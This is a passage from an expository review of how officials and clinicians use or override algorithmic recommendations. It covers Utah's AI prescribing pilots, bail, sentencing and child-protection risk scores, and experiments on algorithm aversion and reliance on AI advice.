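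Utah has let software issue prescriptions. State law reserves prescribing for licensed professionals, so the state signs agreements not to enforce particular rules against a named company for up to a year, with at most two extensions. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene.

The first of these pilots, by the company Doctronic, started in January 2026. Its software renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs but is not allowed to start a drug or change a dose. In the first phase, a physician must authorise every renewal. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the rest to a physician. Doctronic's physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and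 considered 31% of the handovers overly cautious.

A second physician then reviewed the disputed renewals, and the state reported that at least one of the two had found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. That figure is biased in the software's favor because only the disputed cases got a second opinion. If two physicians had independently checked every renewal and each had approved 91%, both would have approved about 83%.

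Utah's Medical Licensing Board learned of the pilot after it had begun. In April, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot. They argued that a doctor must reassess the patient at every refill, because doses may need adjusting and new drugs may interact with old ones (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The state declined to suspend the pilot but later tightened its rules. Originally, the software could have moved to lighter review after 250 renewals in total, an average of just over one per drug. Now it must reach 250 within each group of medicines, and it still needs the state's approval.

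A newer pilot covers first prescriptions. Since October, an app from Nolla Health has scored acne from photographs of patients' faces and chosen among eight creams and gels. Two physicians must approve each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400 patients, physicians review decisions afterwards, and from then on they check at least 10% each month, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The app moves to the next stage only if physicians have agreed with at least 95% of its prescriptions and it has never missed a "hard stop", a patient it should have refused or passed to a physician.

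With 100 cases, the agreement test is fairly strict. An app whose prescriptions doctors would dispute 10% of the time in the long run would have about a 6% chance of passing. The test's weakness is that physicians judge a prescription the app has already written, and the mammography experiment showed that a suggestion can strongly influence a reader. Having physicians choose a treatment before seeing the app's would measure agreement better.

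In October the state also approved a refill service from August AI and an app from Expect Fitness that plans exercises for pelvic floor disorders. Both begin with licensed clinicians reviewing the software's work.

### Why control sits where it does

The insurer's rule for luggage claims, which weighs the cost of a review against the losses it prevents, explains much of the pattern in medicine. The case for using a clinician rather than software is stronger when harm would be irreversible, because a review then prevents larger losses, and weaker when clinicians are scarce, because each review costs more.

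The Utah Office of AI Policy is openly more reluctant to test an application when an error could cause more serious or less reversible harm. An acne cream may cause redness or peeling, but the patient can stop using it. Isotretinoin, an acne pill, can cause severe birth defects. The pilot therefore excludes pills, isotretinoin in particular. It also excludes minors, pregnant women and people with severe acne.

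Reversibility is harder to judge for refills. The American College of Physicians, a professional body for internal medicine doctors, objects that a refill request may be when a doctor notices that a patient is getting worse. Sending the same tablets for another 90 days is harmless for most patients, but others may be harmed by missing a consultation.

Applying the rule also requires the error rates of the model and the clinician, which are known only where the correct answer is later established. In breast screening, biopsies and two years of follow-up establish it. Prescription renewals have no comparable check, so Utah measures whether physicians agree with the software. According to slides from the State of Utah, physicians agreed with Doctronic's software as often as with each other, which would put agreement between two physicians near 91%. Requiring 95% agreement from software would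 make little sense on a task where doctors agree with each other about 91% of the time. The acne pilot's benchmark suits a narrow task with few drugs, on which doctors seldom disagree.

A poor standard of correctness can skew a model's output in every case. Obermeyer and colleagues examined an American algorithm that selected patients for extra care. Its designers used past health spending as a stand-in for illness, but doctors and hospitals spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. In a simulation, replacing spending with a direct measure of illness raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. Clinicians did not make the decision to use spending and could not have detected it from a patient's score.

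A clinician's name usually stays on the decision because of liability. In Utah's pilots, every prescription goes out under a physician's licence, even if no physician has read it beforehand. The state has waived only its own enforcement of licensing rules, so patients can still sue for malpractice, and companies must insure themselves or carry cover for errors by the AI. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not yet worked out whether the company behind the software bears the same responsibility as a doctor who signs. According to Sánchez, doctors who only receive advice from AI may be liable both for following a wrong recommendation and for disregarding a correct one.

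The pressure to give software more of these decisions comes mostly from staff shortages. Lund University, whose researchers led MASAI, notes that breast radiologists are in short supply, and *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection* reports that German screening radiologists interpret hundreds of images a week. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Zach Boyd, the director of Utah's AI office, attributed his state's interest to the shortage of health workers, long waits and high prices. For a patient who would otherwise wait months or go untreated, the fair comparison is between the app and no doctor, and even an imperfect app may be better. Utah's published results don't test this, because the Doctronic figures cover people who used the service and the state has yet to collect robust evidence of benefit.

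Payment may push in the same direction. In July 2026 the US government proposed a separate Medicare category for software-based services, including AI that examines the retina for diabetic disease. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) warns that such software costs its owner almost nothing per extra use, so a fee for every use could increase the number of tests without clearly benefiting patients.

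## What do officials do with risk scores in courts, policing and welfare?

Follow-up in breast screening can show which cancers a radiologist missed. Courts, police forces and welfare agencies also give officials risk scores, but often they cannot find out whether a decision was right. If a judge jails a defendant until trial, for example, the court cannot learn whether the defendant would have missed a court date if released. Officials in these fields usually have formal authority over the final decision, and researchers have recently begun to measure how they use it.

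### How a score reaches an official

In Dane County, Wisconsin, court staff look up an arrested person's record and calculate the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a points system based on criminal history and age, but not race or gender. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes how the judge then uses it. The PSA gives separate scores from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court and the risk of a new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for violent crime. A fixed formula turns these into a recommendation. The judge reads the recommendation alongside a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes hears from the defence lawyer about the person's job and family. The judge can release the person on a signature, which is only a promise to return, or demand cash bail, a deposit the person must pay to get out.

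Many of these tools are simpler than the neural networks used in trading or radiology, but they present officials with the same choice between following and overriding. What it takes to override varies:

| Official | What the official sees | What an override takes |
|---|---|---|
| Bail judge, Dane County | Three scores and a recommendation | The judge's own decision |
| Bail judge, a large mid-Atlantic city | Two scores from 1 to 6 and a recommendation | The judge's own decision |
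| Sentencing judge, Virginia | A recommendation based on a cut-off score | The judge's own decision |
| Child protection call worker, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania | A score from 1 to 20, with a flag on the riskiest cases | A supervisor's approval to close a flagged case |
| Job centre clerk, Poland | One of three categories | A change of category, which the rules made difficult |

### Outcomes that nobody sees

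Suppose a judge releases 60 of 100 defendants, and 6 of the 60 miss court or are arrested again. An algorithm would also have released 60, including 45 of the same people, 3 of whom missed court or were rearrested. The judge jailed the other 15, so nobody knows what they would have done if released. The algorithm's failure rate could be anywhere from 5% (3 in 60), if none of the 15 would have failed, to 30% (18 in 60), if all of them would have, compared with 10% for the judge.

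This is the selection problem, and it can make a result uninformative. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 62 bail judges. They first assumed that everyone in jail would have behaved well if released, and then that everyone would have behaved badly. Under those assumptions, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

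Random assignment solves part of the problem. If chance decides in which cases a judge sees the score, about the same share of defendants in both groups would behave if released. So if she releases more of these defendants in one group, she must be detaining fewer of them there. Researchers can then compare her mistakes with and without the score, even though they cannot count all her mistakes in either group.

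### Bail in Dane County

Dane County ran such an experiment from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The judge received the PSA only if the case number ended in an even digit. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 cases.

Judges' decisions matched the PSA's recommendation in 69.9% of cases when they did not see the PSA and 75.5% when they did. In about 70% of the disagreements, the PSA's recommendation was harsher than the judge's decision. Seeing the PSA made no detectable difference to how often judges made errors, defined as releasing someone on a signature who then got into trouble or demanding cash from someone who would have stayed out of trouble.

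Following the PSA every time would probably have been worse than leaving judges to decide alone, mainly because it would have required cash bail from more people who didn't need it. For violent crime, the judges' decisions were better if unnecessary cash bail counts at least 0.35 times as much as a violent crime by someone released on a signature. For missed court dates, unnecessary cash bail has to count at least 1.63 times as much as a missed date. Below those weights, it is unclear from the data which was better. Llama 3, a language model from 2024, received the same facts about each person and was also harsher than the judges.

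The judges had full authority to disagree with the PSA and had information that it did not use. The experiment is narrow, though. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes it as an evaluation of one judge's use of the tool.

### Bail in a mid-Atlantic city

Angelova and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about an unnamed city. In 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020, judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

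To solve the selection problem, the study uses the court's shift system, which assigns cases to judges more or less at random, so judges with the same shifts see similar defendants. Among defendants with scores below some cut-off, for example, judges who release 80% might see trouble from 12% of those they release, and judges who release 90% might see trouble from 14%. Extending the line to a release rate of 100% gives an estimate of 16% if the algorithm released the whole group. Angelova and colleagues repeated this for many cut-offs, then compared each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants.

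On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all the judges would have improved their results by choosing at random whom to override.

The weaker judges gave too much weight to facts that predict little, such as an address in another state. They also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. In a survey, the stronger judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford.

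The two bail studies may disagree partly because their judges had different amounts of information. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges usually decide before the hearing, based on the written report. The hearing generally lasts less than five minutes, prosecutors almost never attend, and public defenders say little. These judges had all the authority they needed, but little time and little information beyond the report.

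The studies also measure different things. Angelova and colleagues hold the release rate fixed, so they test only whether judges pick the right people to release. The Dane County study compared judges with the PSA's own recommendations, which were strict. A tool can rank defendants well and still do badly if someone sets its threshold too low, which may explain part of the judges' advantage there.

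### Sentencing in Virginia

In the early 2000s, Virginia added a risk score to its sentencing guidelines for people convicted of nonviolent felonies. Those who scored below a cut-off were recommended for diversion, meaning a punishment other than jail or prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019), Stevenson and Doleac compared people just above and just below the cut-off, who differed very little except in the recommendation. Those just below it were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

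The score influenced judges, but it did not achieve what its designers had hoped. Judges diverted fewer than half of the people recommended for diversion. Stevenson and Doleac compared eligible and ineligible defendants before and after the change, and found no effect on the overall use of prison and no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges seemed to use the score less over time.

Age explained much of this. Young people reoffend more, so they score higher, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. After courts began using the score, the probability of incarceration for young defendants rose by 4 percentage points relative to older ones. It would have risen by 15 percentage points if judges had always followed the recommendations. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) calculate that strict adherence would have reduced the number of people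 incarcerated overall but lengthened sentences for the young.

These judges had enough information and authority. They overrode the score because they had aims in sentencing other than preventing reoffending, and a test that counts only reoffending will treat those overrides as mistakes. In the bail cases, the law allows judges in the mid-Atlantic city to consider only the risk of misconduct before trial, so it is fairer to call their overrides errors.

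### Cover for the judge

A recommendation can also change the consequences of a mistake for the official who makes it. A judge who releases someone who then commits a violent crime may face public anger, while hardly anyone notices a person held unnecessarily. Virginia's risk score for sex offenders was meant to allow longer sentences for the riskiest, yet sentences for sex offenders fell on average. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score protected judges politically when they were lenient.

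The economist Alex Albright studied bail judges in Kentucky, who received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in borderline cases. According to *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025), adding the recommendations changed decisions even where the predicted risk was the same. The judges had learned nothing new about the defendant, so the most likely explanation is that a lenient recommendation made them feel safer being lenient.

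By contrast, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain just before the vote. Their decisions soon returned to normal, and misconduct rates barely changed.

Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviews the research on criminal courts and concludes that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing.

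### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Child protection agencies receive far more reports of abuse and neglect than they can investigate. In Allegheny County, call workers decide which reports to investigate. Since August 2016 they have seen a score from 1 to 20, which a model calculates from the family's records. If the score for the predicted risk of a child's removal from home is at least 18, the system marks the case as a mandatory investigation, and a worker who wants to close it needs a supervisor's approval.

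For a time, a fault fed the model wrong data, often zeros in place of the recorded values. Most scores were still close to the correct value, but some were not. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later recalculated the scores and checked what workers had done in 11,802 referrals, some from before the tool was introduced.

When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, workers sent an investigator in almost 60% of the cases whose true score was higher, and in around 30% of the others. Investigators then opened a case or offered services to more than half of the families they visited whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others. Workers did less well with scores that were too high, and clearly corrected for them only in the top band. They declined to investigate 34% of all cases that the system marked as mandatory, and 43% of those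 it marked by mistake.

Workers changed their behaviour when the tool was introduced, so they were not simply ignoring it. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that staff heard the call, could open the same records themselves, and had learned the job without a score. Staff could also get the authority to override a score by asking a supervisor. But they seem to have corrected individual cases without noticing that the system itself was faulty. New staff who have only ever worked with a score might catch fewer errors.

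### Trials in child protection

Grimon and Mills randomised access to a risk score in one American county, where teams of about six social workers meet each weekday morning and have minutes to decide on each report. The trial covered 4,681 reports, and teams could look up a score for only some families. They looked at the score in at least 73% of the decisions where one was available, and were free to disregard it.

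The teams investigated the same share of reports with or without the score, but they chose different reports to investigate. Among children whose teams had the score, hospital visits for injuries were 29% (6 percentage points) lower. The gap in harm between Black, Hispanic, female and low-income children and the rest halved. Notes from the meetings suggest that the score summed up the family's history and let staff concentrate on what the caller had reported.

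Grimon and Mills also estimated the best the score could have done by itself. Teams with the score did about as well as that or better at preventing harm, though the estimate is imprecise. The work belongs to a research programme co-led by the tool's developer, Rhema Vaithianathan, which is a reason for some caution, but the researchers registered their plan beforehand and took the injury figures from hospital records.

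A newer trial, reported in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026), supports the same conclusion. It randomised 4,752 referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. Supervisors who saw a score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave them more services, while lower-risk cases changed little. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and there was no sign that racial gaps widened.

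Two other studies from 2026 found much smaller effects. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) compared meetings in a large western county where, because of a technical quirk, the score could appear in the morning but not in the afternoon. Over about 130,000 observations, staff with the score opened somewhat fewer low-risk cases. They treated higher-risk cases no differently, and the effect faded with time. Vaithianathan develops tools of this kind, so this less favorable result is easier to believe.

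Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, read transcripts of meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where staff discussed 207 reports, some of which had a score. Staff paid attention to very high and very low scores and passed over the middle ones. When they disagreed with a score, they said it was based too heavily on the family's past and did not reflect the present situation. A high score changed a decision only twice.

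A transcript would show when a team reversed itself, but not when the score led a team to look harder at a file and then reach its own view, the effect Grimon and Mills describe. That may explain part of the difference. It doesn't explain why the effect faded in the western county, and the trials were too short to rule out their effect fading too.

### Polish job centres

In 2014, Poland began using a program to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined the kinds of help they could apply for. According to HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, 2% were in the first category, 65% in the second and 33% in the third. People in the third had little chance of help. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to end up there.

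Clerks at Polish job centres could change the category that profiling assigned, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, put the rate at fewer than one case in 100. Changes were rare even though, in the government's own evaluation, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted it changed. The rules made it difficult to change a category. Kuziemski and Misuraca, who compared public-sector systems in several countries in 2020, also mention lack of time and fear of superiors.

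Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, conclude that profiling shut many applicants out of employment programmes and took away their right of appeal. So neither the clerk nor the applicant could do much about a wrong category. The people who wrote the rules had control, and Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025), in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, trace how some of the rule-writing took place behind the scenes. Poland's human rights commissioner challenged the system, arguing that parliament should have decided which data it used. The Constitutional Court ruled against the system in 2018, and the government dropped it.

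### Custody in Durham

Police in Durham, in north-east England, developed the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), a machine learning model that sorts people in custody into low, medium or high risk of reoffending. Custody officers could use it when deciding whether to offer someone a rehabilitation programme instead of prosecution. Its designers deliberately made it more likely to overstate a person's risk than to understate it (Oswald, Grace and colleagues, 2018, *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models*).

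Durham police began a trial of HART, their risk assessment tool, in 2013, but officers did not use its forecasts. ITPro's *Durham police look to AI for custody judgements* reports that 98% of the low-risk forecasts and 88% of the high-risk ones proved right. In a later two-year pilot, both HART and custody officers made forecasts, and *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending* (Thompson, 2022) reports that HART's were slightly more accurate.

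Both results concern prediction. Officers kept full authority, but the trials don't show whether they would have spotted HART's mistakes or copied them. Because HART was built to err towards caution, the useful overrides would mostly lower its risk ratings, and those are the overrides an officer gets blamed for if they go wrong. Durham has since stopped using HART.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

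In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud over childcare benefits and demanded large sums back. Many fell into debt, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

From 2013 the authority used a model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, and sent the highest-scoring ones to an official for checking. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the official received no explanation of why an application had scored highly. An official who is told only that an application is suspect has a strong reason to look for problems.

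The model was only part of the problem. For years the authority read the law as requiring parents to repay the whole benefit even for a small mistake, and the courts accepted this until 2019. The authority also investigated many families through fraud teams that did not need a risk score. Staff lacked information when a case reached them and, under their employer's reading of the law, had no power to reach a proportionate result.

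### Does discretion correct errors or bring bias back?

The same set of studies supports two opposing views on giving officials the last word. Proponents expect officials to catch the model's mistakes, while critics say overrides let in the prejudice that the model was supposed to keep out.

In Allegheny County, staff corrected errors of fact, and could look up the correct facts in a few clicks. Grimon and Mills found that teams could identify which children with high scores would come to little harm. Relying on the score alone would have increased surveillance of Hispanic and low-income families, and the teams avoided this. The score also stopped teams from investigating low-risk Black children more often than other low-risk children, as they did without it.

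Evidence from the courts supports the critics more strongly. According to the survey, the weaker judges in the mid-Atlantic city attached far more importance to race and other demographic factors than the stronger ones did. In the Virginia courts where the score had most influence, sentences for Black defendants rose relative to those for white defendants, partly because Black defendants scored higher and partly because judges were more lenient to white defendants than to Black defendants with the same high score. In an early version of Albright's Kentucky study, as summarised by De-Arteaga and colleagues, judges overrode low and moderate scores more often when the defendant was Black.

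Discretion seems to do more good when officials know something relevant that the model doesn't. The child protection teams also discussed each case as a group, whereas a bail judge decides alone. These working conditions may explain the difference in results, but child protection differs from bail in many other ways, and none of these studies varied the conditions separately.

In principle, courts could keep the good overrides by letting only the best judges override the algorithm. In the mid-Atlantic city, the best 10% of judges were both more accurate and fairer than the algorithm. They were similar to their colleagues in age, politics and experience, although fewer had worked in law enforcement. Angelova and colleagues could estimate how many such judges there were, but even with more than three years of cases, their estimates for individual judges were too uncertain to identify the best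 ones reliably.

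## What makes a person accept or reject a model's output?

The judges and call workers followed some scores and overrode others, and their working conditions probably explain only part of the difference. Courts and welfare agencies seldom learn which decision was right, so much of the evidence on why people accept or reject advice comes from experiments, where the researcher knows the right answer and can change one thing at a time.

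### Following more or judging better

In an invented example, Marta and Owen make the same 100 yes-or-no decisions with advice from a model that is right in 75 of them. Marta follows 66 of the 75 right outputs and 15 of the 25 wrong ones. She also gets the right answer when she rejects the other 10 wrong outputs, so she gets 66 + 10 = 76 decisions right. Owen follows 72 of the right outputs and 20 of the wrong ones, and gets 72 + 5 = 77 right.

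Owen does better, but not because he is better at spotting bad advice. Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell good advice from bad, written d′, from a general readiness to accept advice. It compares the share of right outputs a person follows (the hit rate) with the share of wrong outputs the person follows (the false alarm rate):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Marta's d′ is z(88%) − z(60%) = 1.17 − 0.25 = 0.92. Owen's is z(96%) − z(80%) = 1.75 − 0.84 = 0.91. Marta and Owen tell good advice from bad about equally well, and Owen gets one more decision right only because he accepts more advice.

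Owen's habit helps only when the model is good. If the model were right in 50 of 100 cases, and Marta and Owen each followed the same shares of its output as before, Marta would get 64 right and Owen 58.

As with the insurer's reviewers, these counts do not measure how much the model influenced anyone. Suppose Marta had written down her own answers first, got 69 right, and matched the model in 64 cases. After seeing the model's output, she switched to its answer in 12 of the 21 cases where she was wrong and it was right, and in 5 of the 15 where she was right and it was wrong. So she followed the model 81 times, but it changed her answer only 17 times.

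Researchers increasingly report those two switching rates, here 57% and 67%. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured over-reliance or under-reliance against correct answers, and 10 used this approach. It also warns that people can express high trust in a system merely because it usually agrees with them.

People often keep their own answer when a model contradicts them, even when the model is right. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions on skin cancer, fake videos, rearrests and other subjects. The AI was right 77% of the time. When it contradicted a person, the person adopted its answer in only 34% of the cases where it was right and rejected it in 80% of the cases where it was wrong.

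A rough estimate from the pooled figures suggests that people would have got more answers right by always switching to the AI's answer when it contradicted theirs. In every 100 cases, the AI contradicted the person about 34 times and was right in about 21 of them and wrong in about 13. People gained about 7 right answers by switching and lost between 2 and 3, a net gain of between 4 and 5. Switching every time would have gained 21 and lost 13, a net gain of about 8. Participants were also poor at telling which contrary advice to take, as the averages imply a d′ of about 0.4.

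How people could make better decisions with an AI's help depends on the task. When judging whether hotel reviews were fake, people were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%, so they could have improved a great deal by deferring to it more. On book reviews, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%, so they could have improved much only by getting better at spotting the AI's mistakes.

### Seeing the model make mistakes

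The best-known explanation for rejecting a good model is that people have watched it fail. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) tested this in five experiments in *Algorithm Aversion*. In one, 361 people at a university laboratory acted as admissions officers and forecast how business students would rank among their classmates. A statistical model made forecasts from the same information. Some participants first went through 15 practice cases in which they saw the true result beside the model's forecast, their own, or both, while others had no practice. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or their own for ten new students, with a dollar for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the true result.

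Participants would have earned $1.78 on average by betting on the model's forecasts and $1.38 by betting on their own. Yet those who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it than those who had not. The same thing happened when participants ranked American states by air passengers, where their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's, and when they chose between the model and another participant. Across the five experiments, 83% of those who saw both sets of practice forecasts saw the model do better, but they were still among the least likely to choose it.

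Part of this was a reasonable response to seeing the model's errors. Participants with no practice guessed that the model would be within 5 percentiles for 47% of students, while those who had seen only its forecasts guessed 28%. Judging by the bonuses, the true figure was about 18%, so the people who had seen the model fail judged it more accurately.

People who saw both the model's forecasts and their own still expected the model to hit the target slightly more often than they would, 37% of the time against 32%, but most made the mistake of betting on themselves. Seeing their own errors did not put people off their own forecasts the way the model's errors put them off the model. Dietvorst and colleagues also ruled out a popular explanation, that people think only a human can get a forecast exactly right.

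The choice in these experiments was all or nothing, which may have made rejection more likely. A follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2020), reports that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it even slightly.

*Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports experiments in which laypeople followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. Participants estimated a quantity from a picture, or forecast how popular songs would be or whether people would find each other attractive. The preference weakened when they had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own.

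The two sets of results are more compatible than their titles suggest. Before seeing any forecasting results, Dietvorst and colleagues' participants were also more confident in the model than in themselves. They were more willing to bet on the model against a stranger's forecasts than against their own. People seem to think fairly highly of algorithms at first, think somewhat less of them after seeing errors, and discount any alternative to their own judgement.

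If that is right, aversion should be strongest in jobs where people learn the results quickly, as in trading. An official who never learns how a case turned out has little chance to lose faith in a score, whether or not the score is accurate.

### Confidence and expertise

People who are surer of their own answer are less likely to give it up. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, asked 27 people to solve visual puzzles in which one panel of a pattern is missing. Participants chose an answer, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and then saw the AI's answer. For each extra point of confidence, the odds that they would adopt the AI's answer when it conflicted with their own fell by 42% (odds ratio 0.58, 95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.75).

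For example, someone who switches half the time at a confidence of 3 would switch about 37% of the time at 4 and about 25% at 5. The sample was small and the analysis exploratory, so the size of the effect is uncertain, though its direction is what one would expect.

Holding on to a confident answer is reasonable if confidence predicts accuracy, but in this experiment it seems to have predicted accuracy poorly. Participants rated their confidence at 3.66 on average and solved only 37% of the puzzles alone. They knew the AI had been right about 76% of the time in the past, but they solved only 50% with its answers.

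An experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues supports the idea that people's confidence in themselves affects whether they use a model, separately from their opinion of the model. Some participants earned a bonus for forecasts within 20 percentiles of the truth, while others had to be within 5. Those with the easier target were more confident in their own forecasts but no more confident in the model's, and they chose the model less often, even though the easier target would have helped the model too.

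Logg and colleagues found that experienced professionals who regularly make forecasts relied less on an algorithm's advice than laypeople did, and were less accurate as a result. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) reports that algorithm aversion is often stronger among experts in a field. But experts also have more to contribute when the model is wrong, as the very experienced radiologists did in the mammogram experiment.

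People's willingness to take a model's advice seems to depend little on how much they need it. Berger and colleagues sorted participants by how well they did without AI and found no systematic difference in how readily the best and the worst accepted its advice, even though the worst would have gained most from accepting it.

### The kind of task

Surveys and experiments conflict on whether people prefer advice from AI or from a person. Two research teams have tried to sort the results by task. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) proposes that people prefer AI only if they think it is more capable than a person and that the task does not call for personal treatment. According to MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*, the researchers tested this on more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants. People tended to prefer AI for forecasting a product's sales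 or estimating a painting's age. They were reluctant to use it for diagnosing skin cancer or recommending films, even though it does at least as well as people at both.

A task can seem routine to the person doing it and personal to the people it affects. A recruiter may see ranking CVs as a mechanical job that software does better, while the applicants see it as a judgement about them. The recruiter decides whether to accept the ranking, so the framework would predict little resistance at that decision point, however much the applicants object.

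Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 results from 76,142 consumers and found a small average aversion to AI, with a standardised difference of −0.21. At that size, a randomly chosen consumer responding to AI would respond more favourably than one responding to the alternative about 44% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The effect varied with the field and with what the researchers called the AI. Zehnle and colleagues argue that consumers' resistance is changing fast and is often an artefact of how researchers study it.

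Labels can change behaviour as well as opinions. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) cites a study by Luo and colleagues (2019) in which a chatbot sold as much as professional sales staff. Purchases fell when it disclosed that it was a machine, although its ability had not changed.

People are also more averse to algorithms when a task is subjective or emotional or a decision is high-risk, according to *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025). One reason is that people think an algorithm ignores individual circumstances, which is often true of statistical models. Child protection workers made the same complaint about scores based on a family's past.

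People can respond differently to a model's output even when two tasks both seem impersonal. Cohen and colleagues ran further experiments with visual puzzles and with logic questions from the American law school entrance test. In both, the AI was right on six questions out of ten, and some participants saw the probability it gave to each answer. They chose the AI's answer in 76% of the puzzles it got right, but in only 55% of the logic questions it got right. This is weak evidence, because each group had 20 people and different models supplied the answers. Participants may have accepted the AI's answers more readily on the puzzles because those were extremely hard for people, who solved about a quarter of them alone.

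### Stakes, time and workload

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether people check advice more carefully when they stand to lose something by being wrong. In five online experiments, 3,132 participants were asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated film, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions on which the AI's advice would almost always be wrong.

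In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could ask the AI declined 6%. The effect was about as large when the advice appeared automatically. Across the experiments that did not reward accuracy, people without AI got 27.5% of the questions right and people with it got 9.2%. In the one experiment that measured confidence, it averaged 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it.

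Three of the experiments paid some participants 10 cents for a right answer, charged them 10 cents for a wrong one, and did nothing if they declined. At those rates, answering pays only for someone who is more than 50% sure. These are the results of the fourth experiment, which reminded people of the payments before every question:

| | Declined to answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 32% | 28% |
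| No AI, payment for accuracy | 41% | 27% |
| AI available, no payment | 2% | 11% |
| AI available, payment for accuracy | 8% | 16% |

Payment helped a little. People asked for the AI's advice on an average of 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and got more answers right. But those with AI still declined to answer far less often than those without it. On these figures, the average person with AI would have lost about 36 cents over the six questions, and the average person without it about 3 cents.

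AI sharply reduced people's willingness to decline, with or without payment. Payment raised that willingness slightly, and AI did not weaken this effect, contrary to the researchers' prediction.

The AI was unusually bad at these questions, so the result cannot be explained as sensible reliance on a good adviser. But participants had no way of knowing how bad it was, and in daily life a fluent answer to a film question is often right, which limits how far the result applies. Nobody has yet shown whether people lose the same willingness to decline when the advice is usually correct, or when the stakes are larger than a few cents.

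In real work, people also weigh the effort of checking. Raees and Papangelis report that people are less likely to follow AI blindly when a mistake would hurt, as in an email to their boss, than when little depends on it, as in judging the mood of a tweet. People who lack expertise rely on AI more as the task gets harder, which is also when checking takes more effort.

Time pressure should have the same effect, though there is less evidence for this. Marcoccia and colleagues cite experiments by Shaw and Nave (2026) in which people who consulted an AI that made mistakes became less accurate and more confident, and neither payment nor a time limit removed the pattern. None of the experiments in this section varied how many cases a person had to get through in a day.

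Workload could lead a person to accept outputs she would otherwise check. Suppose a clerk has 60 files and five hours, that checking a file properly takes 12 minutes, and that accepting the model's output takes a minute and a half. To finish, she can check only 20 files and must accept the model's output on the other 40. If the model is wrong in a quarter of cases and she picks files to check at random, about ten wrong outputs go through even if she catches every error in the files she checks. A researcher who looked only at her decisions would call this over-reliance, but she may trust the model no more than a colleague with half as many files does.

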